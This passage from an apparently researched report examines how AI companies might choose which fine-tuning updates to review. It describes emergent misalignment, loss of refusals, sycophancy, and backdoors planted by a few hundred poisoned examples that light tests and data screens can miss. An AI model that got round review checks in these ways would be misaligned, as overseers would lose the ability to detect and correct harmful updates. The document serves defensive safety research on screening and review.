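If size and harm are unrelated, the largest 100 updates are no more likely to be harmful than any others. Two percent of all the updates are harmful, so the company finds:

100 × 20 / 1,000 = 2 harmful updates on average

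Choosing 100 updates at random would do just as well. Either way, the company misses 18 of the 20 harmful updates on average and has about a 12 percent chance of finding none. About 882 of the 900 updates it exempts are harmless, so it could accurately report that 98 percent of its exempt updates were safe, even though it had missed 90 percent of the harmful ones.

A modest relationship between size and harm improves the result. To calculate by how much, we assign every update a size score and a harm score, both with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and count the 20 updates with the highest harm scores as harmful. The table shows the average results for different correlations between the scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the scores rise together exactly.

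| Correlation between size and harm | Harmful updates found | Harmful updates missed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 17.0 |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| 0.8 | 16.8 | 3.2 |

If size and harm have a correlation of 0.3, reviewing the largest updates finds nearly three times as many harmful ones as reviewing the same number at random. A company with no better information would be right to choose by size, but it would still miss about 14 of the 20 harmful updates. To find 18 on average, it would have to review roughly the largest 690 updates, compared with 900 if size and harm were unrelated.

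The correlation is probably higher within one recipe than across several, and nobody knows its value for real updates in general. It could be negative if people kept harmful updates small to avoid review, or if large updates usually included more safety training. If it were −0.3, the company would find fewer harmful updates than if it chose updates at random.

The company could protect itself against that possibility by reviewing the largest 50 updates and a random 50 of the rest. With a correlation of 0.3, it would find about 4.3 harmful updates, compared with 5.6 if it reviewed only the largest. With a correlation of −0.3, it would find about 1.2 instead of 0.4. The random reviews would also show how often small updates do harm, which the company could not learn by reviewing only large ones.

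## Measures that try to predict a fine-tune's effect before release

A company that can't review every update needs a better criterion than size for choosing which ones to review. Researchers have proposed several measures based on the model's internals. Most score the training data before training, and one examines the weights afterward. In tests, these measures often identify the damaging examples within a dataset, but there is much less evidence that they can identify the more dangerous of two updates.

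### Comparing the weight changes that examples would cause

Gradient similarity is the method He and colleagues used to pick 100 harmless-looking Alpaca examples that removed most of a model's refusals. It has four steps:

1. For each training example, compute the gradient, which gives the weight change that one training step on the example would cause.
2. Compute the average gradient for a set of harmful requests with harmful answers, and the average for the same requests with refusals.
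3. Multiply the example's gradient by each average, weight by weight, and add up the products. A large positive total means that the two would move the weights in similar directions.
4. Subtract the total for refusals from the total for harmful answers, and rank the examples by the result.

If g(z) is the gradient for example z, the score is:

score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

Suppose a model has two weights, with g_harm = (3, 1) and g_safe = (1, 3). An example with the gradient (2, 1) scores 7 − 5 = 2, and an example with the gradient (1, 2) scores 5 − 7 = −2. Training on either example would move the weights equally far, but the first makes harmful answers more likely relative to refusals, and the second makes them less likely.

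Multiplying each product by the learning rate gives the approximate drop in error from one training step. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on the first example lowers the model's error on harmful answers by about 0.01 × 7 = 0.07 and its error on refusals by about 0.05. This holds only for small steps, so the score can miss damage that arises when the direction of the updates changes later in training.

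### Screening almost a million examples

A gradient contains one number for every weight. For a model with 600 million weights, computing a gradient for each of 939,343 examples produces more than 500 trillion numbers. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes SimpleLoRIF, which reduces this by using only the model's last four blocks of layers and compressing each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. The team scored all the examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of that size, in 61 minutes on eight H100 processors.

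SimpleLoRIF ranks examples only by their similarity to 43,469 unsafe answers from another public dataset, without comparing them with refusals. The team removed the highest-scoring 20 percent of Tulu 3, called the remainder SafeTulu, and trained four models on it. In separate comparisons, they removed 20 percent at random, by a language model's safety ratings, or by He and colleagues' method. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three runs, when the attacker added an optimised string of characters to each harmful request.

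| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random removal | Language model's ratings | He and colleagues' method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 22 percent is relative and comes from Qwen, where the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a larger relative reduction, 40 percent, but its rate fell by only 4.7 points. The success rate of a second attack, which leads up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation, fell by 3 to 7 points.

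Random removal shows that using less data alone did not produce the benefit, at least for the three small models. Removing more data didn't always help. For Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate fell to 30.3 percent when the team removed 20 percent of the data but was 39.0 percent when they removed 40 percent, slightly higher than with no filtering, possibly because the filter also removes useful safety training. At the 20 percent setting, it discarded about 40 percent of the examples from two safety datasets, including at least one plain refusal.

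Some of the other removed examples would be hard for a person to identify as risky. In one mathematics dataset, examples containing a Python error message were 1.7 times as likely to be removed as the average example. Reddy and colleagues stress that such patterns are only suggestive, because they did not test whether error messages cause the damage.

They also tested the method on emergent misalignment, using 6,000 insecure-code examples and 6,000 secure ones from Betley and colleagues' experiments. They scored each example by its similarity to a model's own misaligned answers. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance.

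The test that produced the 0.865 result used Mistral and Qwen models that had already become misaligned through training on insecure code. When the team repeated the test on the original models, the scores were 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen, so a reviewer who screened the data before training would have done little or no better than chance. The 0.865 result is evidence that gradients can help trace a known problem back to its source, not that they can predict the problem before training.

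### Scoring examples against whole fine-tunes

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues, who tracked Qwen3-8B's weights as it trained on Dolly, used their danger and safety directions to build a risk score for training examples. Each direction is the total weight change from a complete fine-tune. To score an example, they compute the weight change from one training step on it, scale that change to a standard length in each part of the model, and measure how far it points along each direction. The score is the danger measurement minus the safety measurement, summed over all parts of the model.

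Scaling turned out to be essential. Without it, examples with short answers tend to score highly even when they do little harm.

To test the score, the team ranked the examples in a dataset, took five groups of 1,000 from different points in the ranking, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B complied with after training on groups from Dolly.

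| Ranking method | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' risk score | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| He and colleagues' gradient score | 3.5 | 28.9 | 38.7 | 22.4 | 15.6 |

The 12 tests covered three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction. In 10 of them, harm fell steadily from the highest-risk of five groups to the lowest. The team reports this ordering rather than a correlation coefficient. In any one test, five groups would fall into the right order by chance 1 time in 120, so the result is very unlikely to be luck.

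However, the conditions favoured a clear result. The team trained for ten passes at ten times the learning rate of their tracking experiments, to cause more damage. They also computed the scores from versions of the model chosen for their sensitivity to the two directions. With a less sensitive starting point, the highest-scoring group had a compliance rate of 38.4 percent instead of 71.3, and the groups' compliance rates no longer followed the order of their scores.

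### Measuring traits in a model's activations

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, use the model's activations instead of its gradients. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait such as malice or sycophancy. To screen a dataset, a developer measures how far each training answer lies along this direction and subtracts the figure for the answer that the model would have given by itself:

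score = v · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer)

If a training answer measures 5 and the model's own answer measures 1, the score is 4. If both measure 5, the score is 0, because the example teaches the model nothing new about the trait.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) independently tested this screen on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used four datasets, each half good and half bad, and retrained the models after removing the examples with the highest or lowest scores. The screen worked well when the training data was close to the trait, as with bad medical advice and malice. It was less reliable for more distant data, such as mathematics problems with wrong solutions. Influence scores, which use gradients, were more reliable on distant data but took 1,161 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 142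 for persona vectors.

This weakness matters for a screen because people most need help with data that seems unrelated to the harm. With insecure code, for example, training on the full mixed dataset gave a malice score of only about 1 out of 100, but training on a small, highly ranked part of it gave a score roughly ten times as high. Testing the first model would have suggested that the data was nearly harmless.

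*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to lost refusals. It takes 100 harmful requests, each with one answer that complies and one that refuses, and uses the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer as a "compliance" direction. The paper reports a correlation above 0.9 between its score and how compliant GPT-4 judged the answers in various datasets to be. This correlation does not measure how much harm a model does after fine-tuning on those datasets.

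The fine-tuning results are better evidence. Training Llama3-8B on the 1,000 highest-scoring Dolly examples gave an attack success rate of 91 percent, compared with 37 percent for random examples and 2 percent for the lowest-scoring ones. The original model's rate was 12.8 percent, so training on the lowest-scoring examples made it safer. Filtering an ordinary dataset helped less. Removing the riskiest fifth of 10,000 Dolly examples lowered the rate from 79 to 60 percent, still nearly five times the original model's rate.

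### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues propose a measure based on their theory of sensitive directions. Their Overlap Score takes the actual weight change from a fine-tune and calculates how much of it lies in directions that matter for safety:

Overlap Score = Δθᵀ F Δθ

The score matches the theory's formula for safety loss, apart from a factor of one half. To make the calculation feasible, the team compresses the weight change in each part of the model to 4,096 numbers. They describe the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but it requires the finished weight change, so a developer could calculate it before the safety tests but only after training.

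The team fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion on seven datasets. When training changed all the weights, the Overlap Score separated openly harmful data, bad medical advice and risky financial advice from the datasets the team classed as benign. It did not clearly separate 100 Alpaca examples chosen by gradient similarity from benign data, even though these examples raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70 out of 5, compared with 1.76 for 100 random Alpaca examples.

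Data labeled "benign" can also make a model more harmful. On the Qwen model, 100 ordinary mathematics examples raised harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.78 for risky financial advice. A low Overlap Score would have been falsely reassuring in that case.

The score showed no clear relationship with harm in LoRA fine-tunes. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weights, which would make sensitivities measured on the original model poor predictors. Because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune with little compute, the current score is unsuitable for many of the fine-tunes a reviewer would want to check.

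### Do these measures predict harm better than size?

None of these studies directly compared its measure with size as a predictor of harm. *DataShield* allows a rough comparison because it reports results for training on both 1,000 and 10,000 examples with the same settings. The table shows attack success rates in percent on one of the paper's tests.

| Model and data | Lowest-scoring 1,000 | Random 1,000 | Highest-scoring 1,000 | Random 10,000 |
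|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, Alpaca | 1.5 | 36.8 | 63.8 | 23.8 |
| Llama3, Dolly | 2.0 | 37.0 | 91.0 | 79.0 |
| Llama3.1, Alpaca | 0.8 | 26.3 | 47.0 | 61.8 |
| Llama3.1, Dolly | 3.3 | 21.5 | 84.8 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 0.0 | 26.3 | 45.5 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 10.2 | 26.8 | 83.5 | 78.5 |

Using 10,000 random examples instead of 1,000 raised the rate by 35 to 59 points in five of the six rows and lowered it by 13 points in the other. Choosing the 1,000 highest-scoring examples instead of the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones raised it by 45 to 89 points in all six rows. In four rows, the 1,000 highest-scoring examples did more harm than 10,000 random ones.

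This comparison favours the score because it contrasts the two ends of a ranking. Two ordinary updates drawn from the same source would have similar average scores, but the larger one would probably do more harm. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B became less safe as they increased the number of Alpaca examples from 3,000 to 50,000. A developer could try to account for both score and size by adding up the scores of all the examples in an update, but would need to test whether the total predicts harm.

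A larger problem is that methods that rank examples well within a dataset may not give scores that are comparable between datasets. A reviewer may have to compare 500 medical questions with 20,000 lines of code. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines judging a whole dataset as a separate task, in which a method must estimate the unintended behaviour that training will cause from the dataset and a copy of the model not yet trained on it. According to the paper, neither people nor leading language models can do this effectively by reading the data.

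Training settings also affect the outcome, but a score based only on the data doesn't change with the number of passes or the learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein cut the misalignment from insecure code to about a quarter by lowering the learning rate, and no data-only score would have reflected that drop. The Overlap Score reflects the settings because it uses the finished weights.

### What the measures can miss

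All of these methods need a description of the harm in advance, whether as unsafe answers, a trait or a set of ideal refusals, so they could not have revealed emergent misalignment before anyone knew to look for it. Even now, testing for one kind of misalignment leaves others unchecked. Domingues and colleagues found that harmful behaviours can change separately, so a low score for malice would not rule out an increase in deception. Reddy and colleagues tested only general safety and list specific harms such as sycophancy as a gap.

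A partial remedy is to predict which questions a model will answer badly after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on popular and unpopular chemistry answers. A model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning partly predicted its alignment scores on those questions afterward. Such predictions could help testers choose questions, but the training data also affected which answers went wrong.

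Evidence on whether scores transfer between models is mixed. Wang and colleagues' scores kept the five groups in order when transferred between Llama and Qwen, and from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 32-billion-parameter one. SafeTulu also worked on four models, although its scores came from a fifth, much smaller model. Transfer is worse for emergent misalignment, as Paulo and colleagues found with influence scores for bad advice. When Reddy and colleagues used their misaligned Qwen model to compare code with Mistral's harmful answers, the separation score was 0.247, meaning secure code ranked as the more suspicious in about three quarters of pairs.

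Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and unrelated harmful answers is less direct, and so depends more on the particular model. If they are right, a developer could reuse scores for lost refusals across models but would have to recompute emergent misalignment scores for each one.

Most of the tests used open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest model had 32 billion. The measures are therefore untested on the closed models that most people use and on open models with more than 200 billion parameters, where Schreiber and Goldstein saw the most consistent misalignment from insecure code.

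Backdoors may be the hardest case, and the tests of these measures did not include any. If 250 poisoned examples were hidden among 100,000 ordinary ones, they would make up about 0.25 percent of the data and hardly change its average score. The method would pick out individual poisoned examples only if they resembled what it was looking for. Reddy and colleagues suggest combining SimpleLoRIF with separate filters designed for backdoors that have an explicit trigger and a fixed response. A developer who relied only on a general harmfulness score could remove thousands of risky-looking examples and still leave the backdoor in place.

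## Criteria for deciding when a small update needs review

Scores computed from a model's weights or activations can help a company choose which updates to review. The company can also use simpler information: the purpose of each update, the source of the data and the parts of the product that will change. It can run the same test on every version and check how much the model has changed since its last full review. The table compares these criteria.

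| Criterion | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended change | Updates meant to alter refusals, personality or rewards | Side effects, and vague or false descriptions | A short form for each update |
| Source of the data, and who approved it | Unchecked data from outsiders, unauthorised edits | Harm from data that a trusted source supplied in good faith | Record keeping and a second person's time |
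| Effect on safety behaviour, tools or access | New powers and new users, even without any training | Ordinary data that happens to weaken refusals | Many reviews if the product changes often |
| Fixed behavioural test | Common failures of the kinds it covers, whatever their cause | Rare failures, backdoors and anything outside the test | Little computing, some staff time |
| Total change since the last reviewed version | A slow decline over many updates | One small harmful update, if the measure of change is too coarse | Keeping the old version and testing it again |

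### Information available before training

An update's stated purpose is more useful for flagging it for review than for exempting it. OpenAI intended its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to change the model's personality, so a rule requiring review of personality changes would have covered it. The same rule would not have covered the insecure-code dataset, which would have been classed as programming help.

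The source of fine-tuning data can predict risk better than its subject does. Fraser and colleagues had a small Llama model answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than one fine-tuned on the datasets' original answers. With the Dolly questions, one pass made the model safer than it was before fine-tuning, although further passes left it slightly less safe. Because the questions were the same, the damage came mostly from answers the model had not written.

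A model's own answers aren't always safe training data. OpenAI's models probably spread their habit of mentioning goblins through such data, and GPT-4o wrote the number sequences that later made it misaligned when it was trained on them. A useful record of the data's source would therefore include the instructions and rewards that influenced the model's answers.

Checking the data by hand is practical only for small datasets. At one minute per example, a person can read 300 examples in five hours, but 100,000 would take about 42 working weeks. Requiring a named approver takes less work and would catch unauthorised edits like the one at xAI in May 2025, but only if the company's software blocks unapproved changes.

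A change in tools or access can make the same weights more dangerous. A model that sometimes writes insecure code can do more damage once it can install that code on a customer's servers. This criterion also covers edits to the system prompt, which use no training compute or data.

### What a clean test result means

Suppose a tester gives an updated model 300 independent prompts and gets no harmful answers. If the model's true failure rate on such prompts is p, the chance of this result is:

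(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A model that fails on 1 percent of prompts has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent, chance of passing a 300-prompt test without a failure. A clean result on that test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so bringing it down to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

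| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 prompts |
|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 97 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 74 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 22 percent |
| 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 2 percent | 0.2 percent |

A model that fails in 0.1 percent of conversations would pass this test about three times out of four, yet in a product with a million conversations a day it would fail 1,000 times a day.

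The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If the tester wrote 30 questions and reworded each one ten times, the 300 prompts might provide little more evidence than 30, and the true failure rate could be nearly 10 percent. The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the model because it passed. Suppose a team trains ten versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 percent, and releases any that pass. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 39 percent.

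The result also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Testing a model on three hundred short English questions doesn't establish an upper limit on its failure rate in Polish, in long conversations, or when a backdoor's trigger is present, and adding thousands more such questions wouldn't help. OpenAI missed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update in testing for the same reason.

Running such a test takes little compute. If each of 300 prompts and its answer total 500 tokens, the model processes 150,000 tokens, at about 2 operations per parameter per token. That is about 3 percent of the compute estimated earlier for the insecure-code fine-tune, assuming the same model. Judging the answers with a second model of the same size would roughly double the compute. Writing good prompts and replacing those that have leaked into training data probably takes more work than running them.

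### Why the same test can give different scores

A failure rate is harder to measure when it depends on details of the procedure. Fraser and colleagues tested 150 saved copies of fine-tuned models in 2025 and found that safety scores varied with choices that many researchers would consider unimportant. Scores also varied when they repeated the test on the same model without changing it, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. The gap between random seeds mentioned earlier was at most about 40 of the benchmark's 440 requests.

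Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, also mattered. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. When the researchers repeated a request for abuse of Asian students to a fine-tuned Llama model, one answer criticised the user for asking and another called such students enemies of the nation.

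A tester should collect several answers to each prompt, at the settings users can choose, and use the same settings when comparing two versions. If a company repeats the training to make another copy of a model, that copy needs its own test, even if only the random seed has changed.

A test meant to stay fixed may also have to change. During the experiments on GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI warned Fraser and colleagues that it had flagged their account for generating political campaign text. The cause was almost certainly the benchmark's ten questions about promoting political beliefs, so the researchers dropped them and continued with the other 430. A company that dropped questions would have to rescore its older versions on the shorter list before comparing them with newer ones.

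### Comparing each version with the last reviewed one

Comparing each update only with the version before it can miss a gradual decline in safety. Suppose the last reviewed version complies with 5 percent of harmful requests and each of ten updates adds one percentage point. If testers try 300 harmful requests on each version, the margin of error on the first comparison is about 3.6 points, so they would usually miss the change. The tenth update's compliance rate is 10 points above the reviewed version's, with a margin of error of about 4.7 points, so comparing those two versions would clearly show the decline.

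This comparison requires the company to keep the reviewed version and run it again whenever the test changes. The company could also record the distance between the two versions' weights, but only as an extra input. In the experiments by Soligo and colleagues, the solution that changed the weights less had the larger effect on the model's predictions.

### The European code's conditions for a new assessment

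Some existing rules already judge a change by its effect. One is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only this chapter. The Commission begins enforcing the underlying duties on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

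Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a report that explains why its systemic risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. The code's examples include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities (tendencies such as deception) or affordances (such as its access to tools), for instance through further post-training;
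- a material change in how people use the model;
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one;
- new evidence that earlier tests were materially inaccurate.

A provider that makes such a change deliberately must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. The code sets no minimum amount of training for this duty. It mentions training compute only as one possible trigger for lighter tests, alongside time, stages of development and user access. Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

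One exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must normally have completed a full assessment, or have been on the market before the code's publication. The new model must meet three conditions for each systemic risk. The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen, the model scores at most negligibly higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the provider knows of no other difference that could foreseeably increase the risk.

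This category could spare many small updates a full assessment, but it depends heavily on what the provider can foresee, and specialists did not foresee emergent misalignment. The benchmark condition seems to mainly concern capability, because the code allows providers to disregard minor capability increases. The one-prompt fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B could satisfy such a condition, because it removed refusals without raising capability. The loss of refusals should still make it fail the condition on other known differences, but only if the provider had tested for that loss.

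### Changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise future changes to an AI-enabled medical device when it authorises the device itself. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the manufacturer submit a plan with three parts: a description of the changes, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

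Under the FDA's 2024 version of the guidance, a manufacturer documents a change and can release it without a new submission if the plan describes the change and the manufacturer has followed the planned method. If the plan describes the change but the retraining fails or the device misses its performance target, a new submission is probably necessary. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, which generally require a submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA advises manufacturers to include in the plan only a limited number of specific changes that they can verify.

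The system also guards against gradual decline. Manufacturers of many devices seek clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version before those changes, unless the FDA has since cleared a changed version.

An AI company could borrow the idea of agreeing on the test and the pass mark before training, which would stop a team from lowering the standard after seeing the result. But a device that examines skin lesions has a narrow use, so its manufacturer can collect test images that represent the patients and clinics it will serve. People use a chatbot for almost anything, and fine-tuning it on programming can change its advice about marriage, so a change plan for a chatbot would have to test far more than the skill the fine-tuning was meant to improve.

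### Changes to nuclear plants

The US federal regulation *Changes, tests, and experiments* (10 CFR 50.59) allows the operator of a nuclear plant to make some changes without prior approval. It counts a modification as a change if it affects a design function, how the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. Replacing a small valve could therefore count as a change even though rebuilding a car park might not.

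The operator must obtain a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if a change would alter the technical specifications in its licence or meet any of eight criteria. The criteria cover:

- more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident, or of a malfunction in important equipment (four criteria);
- the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result (two criteria);
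- exceeding or altering a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material;
- departing from the method of evaluation behind the plant's safety analysis.

For changes that need no amendment, the operator must write down why and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The operator evaluates each change against the plant's safety report, which is treated as including earlier changes. On a plain reading, this moves the baseline with each change, so several minimal increases could add up.

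The criterion on evaluation methods would be useful for AI. Gupta and colleagues found that misalignment rates depend on the judge and the scoring rules. If a company changed its judge and its model at the same time, it could mistake a more lenient judge for a safer model, so replacing the judge should itself trigger a review.

The rest of the rule is harder to apply to fine-tunes, because nuclear engineers can usually trace the effects of a part. A pump has a documented purpose, and drawings show which systems depend on it. Engineers can use records of how often similar pumps fail to estimate how a replacement would change the risk of an accident. A weight in a language model has no such documentation, and a fine-tune may change billions of weights at once. A developer asked whether a fine-tune could create a new type of accident would therefore have to rely mostly on tests of the finished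 model.

The NRC may soon make the rule more flexible. In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed a broad package of reforms to reactor licensing. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that operators could use calculated risks, such as the frequency of damage to the reactor core, to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in risk. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) explains that they could also change some methods of analysis without prior approval, but only under an acceptable programme for checking those methods. The NRC's chairman said in July that the commission aimed to consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. AI developers have no comparable failure statistics for calculating the risk of a fine-tune.

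### An illustrative procedure

The illustrative procedure below requires review by default but exempts listed low-risk classes of update after a light test. All its limits are invented.

1. The team records the update's purpose, the source of its data and the person who approved it.
2. Testers run a light test on the new version and on the last fully reviewed one. The test has 300 harmful requests and 300 open questions, with five answers to each, and covers every language and format in the update.
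3. The update goes to review unless it belongs to a listed class.
4. An update in a listed class still goes to review if it produces a severe failure that the reviewed version did not, or if its rate of harmful answers on either set is more than 5 percentage points higher.
5. The company reviews a random 5 percent of the updates that would otherwise be exempt, and fully reviews the current model every six months.

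In an emergency, the company can return to the last reviewed version without a new review.

A company would exempt a class of updates from review only after reviewing several updates from that class, made with the same model and training settings. It would suspend the exemption if the model or settings changed. By the same formula used for clean tests, if 50 reviewed updates from a class are all harmless, up to 6 percent of updates in that class could still be harmful, at 95 percent confidence.

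Suppose the list contains date-format corrections, school mathematics with checked answers, and translations from an approved supplier in languages that the light test covers. The company is considering four updates.

| Update | Training examples | Listed class | Light test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad career advice | 300 | No | Fails | Review |
| School mathematics | 100 | Yes | Depends on the model | Review if it fails |
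| Translations | 200,000 | Yes | Passes | Release, unless chosen at random for review |
| Edited system instruction | 0 | No | May pass | Review |

A rule that required review only above 1,000 examples would send the translations to review and exempt the other three.

The bad advice might come from a contractor whose work nobody checked, in a file labelled "career advice". The file goes to review because career advice isn't on the list. The light test would almost certainly catch the problem too, because in experiments by Paulo and colleagues, even the mildest selection of about 300 such examples caused frequent misaligned answers. The open questions are essential here because a model trained on such advice may still refuse obviously harmful requests.

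The mathematics examples are the hardest to judge in advance. In tests by Springer and colleagues, 100 ordinary mathematics examples made a small Qwen model much more harmful, while a LoRA fine-tune on mathematics left a Llama model almost unchanged. A person reading the file would see nothing worrying in correct answers to school problems, so the company depends on the light test to tell these outcomes apart.

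The translation update is by far the largest of the four, but at 100 tokens per example and one pass, it has only 20 million tokens, about one 900,000th of an 18-trillion-token pretraining set. A company that also reviewed every update above, say, 1 percent of pretraining compute would still exempt it. The exemption carries some risk, because 250 poisoned examples could plant a backdoor that the light test would not trigger. Checking the supplier offers some protection, though a trusted supplier can unknowingly pass on poisoned text.

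The edited instruction might tell a chatbot to match the tone of the posts it answers. A light test of separate questions could easily miss the harm, which starts when the chatbot replies to an extremist post. A reviewer who read the instruction could test it with hostile posts. Some edits carry less risk, such as spelling corrections, which the company might eventually add to its list.

### Whether a company can afford this

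Reviewing every update in full could take too much staff time. If a company makes 1,000 updates a year and a full review takes 40 hours, reviewing them all would take 40,000 hours, the work of about 20 people. It would also delay fixes, including those that make the model safer.

Reviews can come in tiers, however. Suppose the light test takes one hour of staff time and a focused review, which covers only what the change seems likely to affect, takes eight. If 800 updates belong to listed classes, 40 of those fail the light test and random selection adds 38 more, the company reviews 278 updates. If 200 of these need only a focused review, the annual cost is:

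light tests: 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 hours

focused reviews: 200 × 8 = 1,600 hours

full reviews: 78 × 40 = 3,120 hours

six-monthly reviews: 2 × 40 = 80 hours

The total is 5,800 hours, or 14.5 percent of the time needed to review every update in full. These figures are also invented, and the saving depends mainly on how many updates belong to listed classes.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a similar structure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, mainly to show how a company might follow the European code. The developer carries out a full assessment before release and whenever the model changes materially. It runs lighter tests after each phase of post-training, before giving the model new tools and before widening access. METR does not present the framework as a recommendation and does not believe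 it would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

The European code likewise allows providers to reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. But in a focused review, the reviewer must guess what the change will affect, and the obvious guess would have been wrong for fine-tuning on insecure code. Every focused review should therefore also use the results of the broad light test.

Teams with deadlines will want to exempt more classes of updates from review, and managers may agree. Random reviews give the company evidence for removing an exemption that turns out to be risky, but this helps only if whoever decides the exemptions isn't also responsible for the release date.
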